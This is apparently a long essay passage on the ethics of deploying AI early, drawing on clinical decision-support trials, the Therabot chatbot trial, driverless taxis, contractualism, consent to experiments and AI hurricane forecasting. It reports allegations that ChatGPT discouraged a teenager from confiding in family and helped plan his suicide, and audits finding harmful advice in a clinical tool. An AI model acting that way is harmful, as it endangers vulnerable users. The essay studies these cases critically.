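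The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a small benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial because of the logistics and cost. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it sees that many patients in a little over four months, though not all would be eligible. Mateen wants to bring the tool to health systems around the world. If they introduced it at randomly chosen clinics first, the rollout could show whether the tool reduces failures.

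As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. A study in Nigeria suggests why better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics examine patients, write care plans, and revise them after reading a language model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated each patient, so neither plan affected anyone's care. The doctor later judged both plans without knowing which was the revised one.

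The workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, which most workers found helpful. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no clear improvement in detecting malaria, urinary infections and anemia. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

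This is worrying for AI Consult, because it relies mainly on clinicians to reject bad advice. Penda's staff audited 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, a sample of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

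In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice reached the final notes. In 118 other visits, a risk in the clinician's original notes no longer appeared in the final version. If the risks were about equally serious, the tool did more good than harm, but by less than two to one. In the later trial, the panel judged 4.2% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. No serious harm was traced to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

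### Therabot and its supervisors

The clinics in Kenya and Nigeria at least had someone to see the patient, but in mental health the alternative is often no care at all. Since 2019, researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a chatbot trained on dialogues based on established therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 American adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Almost 75% of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

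Therabot prompted its users daily for the first four weeks. They could still use it for the next four weeks but received no prompts. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average improvement on a 27-point depression scale.

| Time since the start | Improvement with Therabot | Improvement on the waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
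| 8 weeks | 7.9 points | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |

Dartmouth announced that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users. But people on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as much over eight weeks. Therabot's benefit is the difference between the two groups, which is worthwhile but much smaller than 51%. Its users also improved more than people on the waiting list on anxiety and concerns about weight.

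*Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter from the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network published by MindSite News, objects that Therabot's developer ran the trial and compared Therabot with doing nothing. Independent researchers should repeat the trial, but doing nothing is the right comparison for people who would otherwise get no help. That comparison can't support the Dartmouth team's further claim that the results match those of ordinary outpatient therapy, because the trial did not assign anyone to a therapist.

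Other trials have had mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a modest benefit for depression across ten studies, but none for anxiety across eight. In one trial that did include human care, students who used a conversational AI had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

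Staff also read every Therabot reply after it was sent. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, or about once for every four users. At that rate, a million users would need about 260,000 interventions in a couple of months. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and a company that released it without supervision would be offering a different system. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, most other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

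The trial was also far too small to rule out rare disasters. By the 3/n rule, even if none of the 106 users had been harmed, the trial would exclude only harms that affect more than about 3% of users. In July 2026 Therabot was still in beta testing, with further trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Its developers have founded a company to release it with clinical monitoring.

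### General chatbots used as therapists

People can already confide in ChatGPT while they wait for Therabot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of product in a small trial of 147 adults. For three weeks, one group used a therapy chatbot, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third did neither. Both chatbot groups improved more than the third on one of two depression scales, and neither chatbot clearly did better than the other.

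A general chatbot may therefore help someone with mild symptoms about as much as a specialized one. But the trial excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, and it was too small to compare how safely the two products handle a crisis, when supervision matters most.

Several families blame general-purpose chatbots for the deaths of relatives. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. His mother sued, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more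 than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

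These figures show how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not whether it helps or harms them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among them even if ChatGPT had no effect. A chatbot that raised or lowered the rate by 1% would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and nobody could see this in the total. The lawsuits can reveal how a chatbot failed a particular person, which is a good reason to fix it, but neither they nor stories from grateful users can show its overall effect.

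Therabot's results and the deaths linked to ChatGPT are evidence about different kinds of product, a supervised therapy tool and an unsupervised general chatbot, so neither shows whether the other kind is safe. The law doesn't always follow this distinction. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals can still use AI for administrative and supporting work. Because the law applies to products offered as therapy, it restricts a tool like Therabot more than a general chatbot whose maker doesn't call it a therapist, though many people may use it as one.

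The FDA faces a similar problem, because whether it treats software as a medical device depends largely on what the maker says the software is for. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had yet authorized. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, testified. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression, and how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription.

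California regulates companion chatbots whether or not their makers call them therapy. A law signed in October 2025 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users afterwards. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, the American Psychological Association advises against relying on generative AI for psychotherapy at all and considers adolescents, isolated people and those with an existing diagnosis most at risk.

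### Is it better than nothing?

Defenders of early use can reply that this advice does little for someone who has no therapist. Jacobson points out that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If these people would otherwise get no care, and a tool is better than none, withholding it makes them worse off.

The reply is sound if both conditions hold, but each needs evidence. Many people on the waiting list in Therabot's trial improved without treatment, so a tool has to do better than that. The evidence also comes largely from people outside the groups that most lack care. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* reports that trials of therapy chatbots mostly cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. About 60% of Therabot's participants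 had a university degree. The shortage of care is most alarming for people with psychosis in poor countries, and a trial of mostly degree holders with moderate depression is weak evidence that a tool would help them.

Some users would also have found care if the tool had not existed. Let b be the tool's average benefit compared with no care, c the average benefit of ordinary care compared with no care, and s the share of users who would otherwise have had ordinary care. Those users gain b but lose c, so the average effect on all users is

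b − s × c.

The tool does good on average as long as s, the share of users it draws away from ordinary care, is below b/c, the tool's benefit divided by that of ordinary care. If the tool improves depression by 2 points and ordinary care improves it by 5, the tool does good unless it draws away more than 40% of its users. That share would be high in a place with hardly any therapists, but perhaps not at a university with a free counseling service. The average could also hide a serious loss to a few people in crisis who needed a human, so researchers should calculate the effect on them separately.

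Researchers could measure s by randomly offering a chatbot to half the people on a waiting list, then comparing how many in each half accept an appointment when their turn comes. Most existing evidence is about a different kind of displacement, in which chatbots replace friends and family. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, became more satisfied with their relationships, but controlled trials still have to confirm this. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) looked at AI use more generally and found that people were less lonely and socialized more when they stopped. A purpose-built tool might encourage people to see their friends while a general one keeps them talking to it, so researchers need to test each product separately.

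A tool could also make the shortage permanent if governments treat it as a reason not to train more staff. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the OECD average, according to the team that ran the Kenyan trial. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved patients' outcomes, an effect no one has yet shown for AI Consult.

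The tool need not take money from doctors, however. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits, though software and coaching cost more. The greater danger is that a cheap tool makes the shortage seem less urgent. Researchers could test for this by comparing hiring, training places and health budgets over several years in districts that adopt a tool early and similar districts that adopt it later. A short trial could not detect the effect. A government could reduce the risk by committing to staffing levels before it adopts the tool.

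A chatbot may harm some people who would have recovered on their own, for example by convincing someone with a passing low mood that they are ill or by encouraging them to dwell on it. Average scores can hide this harm because large gains for some users can outweigh losses for others. Trials should therefore report how many people got worse in each group, with separate figures for those whose symptoms were mild at the start. If 2% of untreated people got worse and a chatbot raised this to 3%, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group, compared with about 105 in Therabot's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

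The remaining objection is that companies test their tools on people who have little power to refuse. In the first Kenyan study, Penda gave the tool to clinicians as part of its routine work to improve care. The study excluded data from patients who didn't sign Penda's general consent form, but those patients could still see a clinician who used the tool. In the later trial, patients gave written consent, and only about 3% of eligible patients declined. Those who agreed may have trusted the clinic or had nowhere else to go.

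Clinics could test whether patients accept the AI tool only because they have no alternative by offering them a choice between clinicians who use it and clinicians who don't, with the same wait for each. If nearly everyone still chose the tool, it would be harder to argue that they lacked a real choice. Researchers should also record whether the communities that took part can get the tool afterwards at a price they can afford.

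Clinicians in poor clinics already make many mistakes, so refusing to run trials there would not protect patients from bad care. It would also leave those clinics to rely on evidence from richer places with different diseases, medicines and staff. The Nairobi and Nigerian studies both tested a tool on people with limited access to care without taking any of that care away. In Nairobi the control group received the usual care, and in the Nigerian study a doctor treated every patient.

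## Causing harm, allowing harm and imposing risk

Suppose human drivers in a city would kill ten people next year. If driverless taxis replaced them, those ten would live, but the taxis would kill three people who would otherwise have lived. Deaths would fall from ten to three, so premise 2 would hold easily. Premise 5, that early use does not wrong the people exposed to it, is harder to settle. The families of the three could say that their relatives died because a company and a city decided to take a risk with them.

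Someone who refuses the taxis for this reason gives more weight to a death the taxis cause than to one they prevent. If a caused death counts as much as w prevented ones, the taxis are acceptable when 3w is at most 10, which means w can be up to about 3.3. Someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should therefore accept them. The view that no number of prevented deaths can make up for a caused one rules out the taxis, but it also rules out most new roads and many medicines.

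### Whether the distinction binds regulators

Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In Philippa Foot's version, which Lee discusses in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, it matters whether someone starts the sequence of events that kills people or lets one already under way continue. A company that sends out driverless taxis starts the sequence that kills the three. If it leaves the cars in the garage, human drivers kill the ten, and the company has only failed to stop them.

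The line between causing and allowing harm is less clear in medicine. When a program misses a stroke, the stroke itself injures the patient. But if the hospital used the program to replace a doctor who would have caught the stroke, the hospital took away a protection the patient already had, which is closer to causing harm than to failing to help.

Whoever licenses the system may be in a different position from the company. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that governments can't excuse deaths by saying they merely failed to act, because a government always has some policy in place and can only choose between policies. By this reasoning, a city council that bans the taxis has chosen the policy under which ten people die. The paper assumes that each execution prevents about 18 murders, a finding that other researchers dispute, but its point about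 governments doesn't depend on that number.

Sunstein and Vermeule also see plausible reasons to treat individuals' acts and omissions differently. People who had to prevent every harm they could would have no life of their own, and someone who injures a stranger usually shows a worse character than someone who fails to help one. But officials can't complain that preventing deaths restricts their liberty, since it is their job. And if regulators refused to adopt a car or drug safety rule that would save many people, hardly anyone would excuse them because they had not intended the deaths.

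Critics think this argument has unacceptable implications. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the same logic would justify a state in committing any injustice that promised a net gain. Lee gives the example of the federal speed limits, which Congress repealed in 1995. A later study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Lee thinks Sunstein and Vermeule would have to say that the government killed those people, and that an absurdly low speed limit might be morally required. Sunstein and Vermeule can partly answer this, because they allow a government to weigh deaths against benefits, as when it builds a highway knowing that some workers will probably die.

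Lee agrees that governments can't avoid acting, but argues that this doesn't refute Foot's distinction, since a person can allow harm by acting as well as by doing nothing. Lee thinks a duty to protect does weaken the distinction. Lee imagines a mother in a prison camp who can free her five children only by killing another prisoner, who has murdered someone. Her duty to her children makes it much less obvious that she must refuse than if the five were strangers. Yet a father may not kill a healthy person to obtain organs for his five children, so a duty to protect doesn't permit everything. Lee concludes that a government must protect people and respect limits on its own power, and that when these duties conflict, the duty to protect doesn't automatically take priority.

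Licensing driverless taxis is easier to defend than an execution or the theft of organs, because nobody intends the three deaths and saving the ten doesn't require anyone to die. A regulator also has a duty to protect all 13 people, so w should probably be close to 1 for a regulator, and avoiding responsibility for the three deaths would be a poor reason to refuse the taxis. The company has no such duty to the ten, so it would not wrong them by staying out of the city. But if it enters, it can't excuse the three deaths by pointing to the ten it prevented, and it may owe the victims' families compensation.

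### Whether preferring the present is only a bias

People may also resist the taxis because they are used to human drivers. Psychologists have found that people tend to favor whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service and 58.3% of those with less reliable service chose to keep what they had. Only 5.7% of the first group chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the second group had, and only 5.8% of the second group chose the more reliable service.

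Wording also affects people's choices. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord also describe, people imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. When researchers said that one program would save 200 of them, 72% preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone. When researchers said instead that 400 people would die under the same program, 22% preferred it. A city's decision may likewise depend on whether its officials hear "ten people saved" or "three people killed".

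Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this kind of bias, which they apply to raising human intelligence. Suppose someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse overall. If they think decreasing it would also make things worse, they believe the present level is the best available, at least compared with levels near it. Few levels can be the best, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were, and they need to explain why it is.

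To apply the test to automation in cars, we can ask opponents of driverless taxis whether they would also remove automatic emergency braking from human-driven cars. Most would not, so they have to explain why today's amount of automation is right. They have a good answer if emergency braking has a long record and the taxis don't. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains, so the dispute again depends on premise 2. Someone who thinks cities should have fewer cars of every kind passes the test easily, because they don't favor the status quo.

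The test also doesn't work at the end of a scale, where change is possible in only one direction. Minneapolis has no driverless taxi service to reduce. Similarly, someone who opposes putting any lead in drinking water doesn't have to explain why a negative amount wouldn't be better.

A second version of the test avoids this problem. Suppose a new kind of phone distracts drivers and adds seven road deaths a year. The city licenses driverless taxis, which prevent ten deaths a year and cause three, so the total returns to its old level. Years later the phones disappear, but the taxis still save seven people a year on balance. Few people would then ban the taxis and let deaths rise by seven. Bostrom and Ord argue that anyone who would keep the taxis has a strong reason to think they would have been worth introducing even without the phones.

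This is a good argument for a proven system but a weaker one for early deployment. By the time the phones disappear, the city has watched the taxis for years. A council deciding now has no such record, so it is reasonable to treat the two situations differently. Bostrom and Ord also set aside moral limits on how a government may bring about good results. Their tests can reveal bias in how people judge the total, but they can't show that the three families have no complaint.

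### Who bears the risk

If the three people who died were among the ten who would have died anyway, nobody would be worse off. But in the example they are different people, and a total of lives saved and lost doesn't reflect that. Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, accounts for this difference by considering each person's objection to a policy separately. A policy is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject it, and small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a large loss to one.

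Many contractualists measure these objections by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, so the results depend on how the risk is distributed. The table assumes a city of a million people.

| Who would die | People whose risk rises | People whose risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with equal probability | none | everyone, by 7 in a million a year |
| The ten among 400,000 people who travel by car, the three among 600,000 who walk | walkers, by 5 in a million | car users, by 25 in a million |
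| The three among 20,000 wheelchair users, the ten among everyone else | wheelchair users, by 150 in a million | everyone else, by about 10 in a million |

If everyone shares the risk equally, everyone's prospects improve and nobody has grounds to reject the taxis, even though three people will later turn out to have been unlucky. This is the strongest case for early use. If the taxis endanger wheelchair users, each of them loses about 15 times as much as anyone else gains, and they could reasonably reject the policy although it saves the same seven lives. Whether walkers could reject it is harder to judge. Each walker loses less than a car user gains, but the city introduced the taxis that add to their risk, and other people get all the benefit.

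Some contractualists object to judging by prospects. Each of the three loses a whole life, and telling the families that the risk was only a few in a million doesn't make that loss smaller. But if a complaint counts in full however unlikely the death was, the ten people who would die without the taxis have equally strong complaints, and it seems reasonable to choose the option with fewer deaths. Judging by outcomes therefore strengthens the three families' complaint, but not enough to rule out the taxis.

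Another weakness of judging by prospects is that they depend on what people know. If nobody has tested how well the software detects wheelchairs, a wheelchair user's risk looks the same as anyone else's, and a company could remove wheelchair users' objection by not testing. The relevant prospects should therefore be those that reasonable testing would reveal. Counting deaths by group would also help after release. At the human drivers' rate, 20,000 wheelchair users would have one road death every five years, so three in a single year would stand out in a separate count.

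The approach also fails to account for possible disasters. In the earlier example, the system with a possible hidden defect lowered a region's expected deaths but had a one-in-ten chance of tripling them. If everyone in the region shares the risk equally, each person's prospects improve, so no individual has an objection. A regulator who wants to avoid such a gamble has to consider the total number of deaths as well as each person's prospects.

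### People who never agreed

A driverless taxi puts pedestrians at risk as well as the passengers who chose to ride in it. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to put others at risk without their consent. They admit that ordinary driving does this all the time, and that the law allows risks that a lower speed limit would remove. Still, the public strongly supports laws against drunk driving, which suggests that people resent risks they consider unnecessary.

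Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so their lack of consent can't by itself decide between human drivers and driverless cars. The important question is whether driverless cars expose pedestrians to more danger than they already face. Sparrow and Howard conclude from this that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to other people, they argue, it is wrong for humans to drive, because a person at the wheel is then like a drunk robot. A car that protected its passengers well but hit more pedestrians would fail this standard even if it reduced total deaths, though Waymo's figures show far fewer pedestrian injuries.

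The rule against selling less safe cars conflicts with the earlier argument for releasing slightly worse cars because they would improve quickly with use. In the simplified version of RAND's example, these cars would cause about 40 extra deaths at first and go on to save about a million people. If that outcome were certain, it would be hard to refuse it because of the 40 deaths. But nobody can promise the improvement, and the 40 would have died so that the company could learn something that helps other people. Sparrow and Howard's rule is therefore sound in practice, though it may not hold in every imaginable case.

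Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that under certain conditions driving an ordinary car would become as wrong as driving drunk. Under those conditions they would also ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars, which they compare to compulsory vaccination. The comparison is useful because a vaccine, like an autonomous car, can harm a few people who would otherwise have been unharmed. But a vaccine goes through large trials before anyone makes it compulsory, so the comparison supports requiring a proven technology more than releasing an unproven one.

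Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to bring about the change. Someone hurt by a person driving a car that could have driven itself would sue the driver for negligence in taking the wheel. To win, the injured person would have to show that the software was less likely to crash than that driver, in general or in that situation. Showing that the software is safer than human drivers on average wouldn't be enough, because it may not be safer than a careful driver. The case against human driving is therefore much stronger for dangerous drivers than for careful ones.

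### Failures that a careful person would avoid

Koopman, the engineer who warned about fleet-wide software updates, argues that driverless software should be held to the same duty of care as a human driver, and that being safer than the average driver isn't enough. A driverless car can have a good overall record and still do something that would count as negligence in a person. For example, Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, where any careful driver knows to stop. A person who passed a school bus and hit a child could not defend themselves by showing that they had fewer crashes than average.

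One reply is that machines and people make different mistakes, and that an obvious mistake is no worse for its victim than a subtle one. The hypothetical stroke program misses 12% of strokes, and doctors miss 17.5%. Even if a third of the strokes the program misses would be obvious to any doctor, patients would still be better off with it, and a hospital that rejected it because its mistakes looked foolish would harm them.

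But although the total justifies having the system, it doesn't justify leaving a defect in place. If a cheap repair would prevent two of the three deaths that the taxis cause, the company can't defend those two by pointing to the ten it prevents, because it could have prevented all twelve. A system with a known defect should be compared with the repaired system. Obvious mistakes matter here because they are often the ones that engineers could have foreseen and corrected. Similarly, the hospital could have a doctor check the program's negative results for strokes that are easy to see.

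A regulator could also set a maximum rate for the worst failures and consider a system's benefits only if it stays below that rate. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this for systems built on language models. They weigh a wrongly issued refund against the system's benefits, but require the probability of a severe clinical error to stay under a fixed limit, whatever the benefits. Such a limit stops a company from offsetting serious injuries with many small conveniences. But it can also lead to more harm where existing practice is bad. If the limit for missed strokes were 10%, the hospital would have to reject the program and go back to doctors who miss 17.5%.

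### Consent, equipoise and objections to experiments

Medical researchers normally ask people's permission before giving them an experimental treatment. They also look for clinical equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which of two treatments is better. If experts already knew that one was worse, giving it to half the patients would wrong them. Equipoise doesn't replace consent, because patients may care about different things. Meyer, Heck and colleagues give the example of a trial that compared removing a breast with removing only the tumor (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). Many women would have had a preference even if both operations treated the cancer equally well.

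Equipoise, when experts disagree about which option is better, can help decide when to release an AI system to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with one that doesn't have it. Releasing the system before there is much evidence may give people the worse option, and withholding it once the evidence clearly favors it leaves people worse off. In between, a comparison is fair to both groups. Evidence from one place may not settle the question in another. Experts might agree that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers in Phoenix but disagree about Minneapolis in January, so it could be fair to open some randomly chosen Minneapolis districts to the taxis before others.

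A city can't ask every pedestrian for permission to allow driverless taxis, the way a clinic can ask each patient before using AI. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would let one person keep the taxis out. The nearest substitute is a public decision by elected representatives. This is weaker than consent because a majority who ride in taxis can vote to impose risk on a minority who walk. It works best when everyone's risk falls, which is also when contractualists see no grounds for objection.

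Running such a comparison openly may provoke more protest than releasing the system everywhere. Meyer and colleagues asked 5,873 people, across 16 studies, to judge decisions by people such as a hospital director or a doctor. Some read that the decision-maker had introduced policy A for everyone, some that the decision-maker had introduced policy B for everyone, and some that the decision-maker had randomly assigned people to A or B to see which worked better. In the scenario about driverless car design, 11.5% objected to one policy and 19% to the other, but 28% objected to the test.

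Consent seems to be part of the explanation. In the four experiments where the researchers analyzed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made this complaint, although nobody had agreed to that either. People also objected to a test when chance already determined who got what. In one scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and some doctors prescribed one drug and some another. People still disliked testing the two drugs more than leaving things as they were.

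Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose that 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with either ingredient is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, none of whom mind experiments. This could account for the whole result for driverless cars. If people's objections to the two policies were independent, the share who objected to at least one would be

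1 − 0.885 × 0.81 ≈ 28%,

exactly the share that objected to the test.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people each judge both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, including the hospital and the walk-in clinic, people on average rated the test below the policy they liked less, which Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation can't account for. The exception was driverless cars, where the test scored 3.62 out of 5, the policy each person liked less scored 3.31, and 42% of people ranked the test as the best of the three options.

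So people seem to dislike some experiments in medicine, but there is little sign that they dislike testing driverless cars in particular. Opinion about the medical experiments was also divided. In the walk-in clinic scenario, 27% objected to the experiment while accepting both policies, but 59% ranked the experiment first. The scenarios were short and imaginary, and people may react differently when they or their children are involved.

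A regulator should not treat a lack of protest as consent. A hospital that switches every patient to an untested program exposes all of them to its unknown flaws and has no comparison group that could reveal them. Switching only half the patients would expose fewer people and teach the hospital more. Meyer (2019) concludes in the slides *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* that health systems often have an ethical obligation to experiment. Honesty about the uncertainty might make experiments easier to accept. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website for medical researchers, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking for their help in finding out.

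### Whether machines should have to be much safer

Many people would not accept a system even if it were plainly safer than humans. In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published a survey of 499 people and concluded that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the public to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. The taxis in the opening example are only 3.3 times as safe as human drivers, so they would not meet the public's standard. Someone who thought causing a death was four or five times as bad as allowing one would also reject them, though the survey doesn't show that people reason this way.

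Slotkin considers this a double standard that leads to deaths. Researchers have found in many countries, over several decades, that nearly every driver believes they are better than average. People therefore compare a driverless car with an idealized version of themselves, and a car that drives better than the actual average driver still seems worse to them. Slotkin adds that strong safety data have not made the public trust the cars more, because people can be safe without feeling safe.

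Many drivers overestimate their own skill, but some really are better than average and would take on more risk by riding in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. That is a fair reason for them to keep driving, but not for keeping the cars away from other people. It also doesn't apply to pedestrians, who benefit from safer cars however well they drive themselves.

There are better reasons to hold machines to a higher safety standard than people. The measured advantage may be wrong, especially for deaths, and requiring a margin protects people if it is. A bad update can affect a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. A human driver usually shares the danger and can go to prison for recklessness, but an empty driverless taxi has nobody aboard to be hurt or punished. Engineers can also often correct a fault in every car once they find it,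 which nobody can do with human drivers.

None of these reasons supports requiring machines to be a fixed number of times as safe as human drivers, such as five. The extra margin required because the evidence is uncertain should shrink as the evidence improves. The danger of a bad update is a reason to control updates and limit the size of the fleet, and the lack of a driver to punish is a reason to hold the company responsible. Dealing with these problems by refusing every system that falls short of the multiple can lead to more deaths. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region and a proven system would kill 50, a five-times rule would keep that system off the road and lead to 50 more deaths a year until a safer system met the rule.

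## Limited and staged release

A regulator that allows early use still has to decide how many people to expose at first. In a staged release, use expands in steps, and each step depends on the evidence from the one before. The first step can expose nobody, as when a program runs alongside existing practice but no one acts on its output. The last step is release to everyone, with a duty to report harm.

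### Van de Poel's 16 conditions

Van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment and lists 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. The table groups the conditions by purpose and gives the premises each group mainly protects.

| Purpose | Conditions | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting harm | Contain the risks; expand deliberately; stay flexible and avoid getting locked in; do not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises; be able and willing to change or stop | 2 and 4 |
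| Learning | First use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks; monitor effects; have good reason to expect a benefit; settle who is responsible for what | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Consent | Inform people; get approval from a democratic body; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw | 5 |
| Fairness | Protect vulnerable people, leave them out or make sure they benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | 5 |

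Several forms of limited and staged release respond to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: by the time people know what a technology does, it may be too entrenched to change. Expanding in small steps lets a regulator learn some of what the technology does while it is still easy to change.

Van de Poel's condition about benefit is weaker than premise 2. It requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to weigh its benefits against its risks. That standard is too lenient for driverless taxis, whose record allows at least a rough comparison with human drivers. It may be the most anyone can ask of a new kind of therapy chatbot, but then the first release should be small enough that few people are harmed if premise 2 turns out to be false.

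Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body, and adds rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it so that the majority can't sacrifice a few people. A patient can stop using a prescribing app, but a pedestrian can't withdraw from a street with driverless taxis, so the fairness conditions matter more for taxis.

### Hurricane forecasts before anyone relies on them

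Parallel running works especially well for weather. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. After the season it compares each forecast with what the storm did. A new model can forecast the same storms, and within five days anyone can see which forecast was closer. Unlike a judge's decision on bail, the forecast also has no effect on the outcome.

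The National Hurricane Center adopted AI models in stages. It tested them with partners before using them for any operational decision, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. In late June 2025 it began using AI models in its operations, and forecasters consulted an experimental one from Google DeepMind alongside their usual tools. People still write the official forecast, but in 2026 the center added that model to some of its "consensus aids", which blend several models' forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

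Strictly speaking, parallel running ended when forecasters began to look at the model, because a bad prediction could then influence the official forecast. But the model was one guide among many, and the checking continued. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored the 2025 season. The center's 240 official Atlantic forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific it did especially well from two to five days ahead. Hogsett's claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model was therefore no longer quite true of storm tracks in 2025.

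The season's 240 forecasts covered only 13 storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The comparison with DeepMind's model also left out the first two storms, which came before the model was available. Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Blending the new model with others was a sensible response because it reduces the influence of a bad run.

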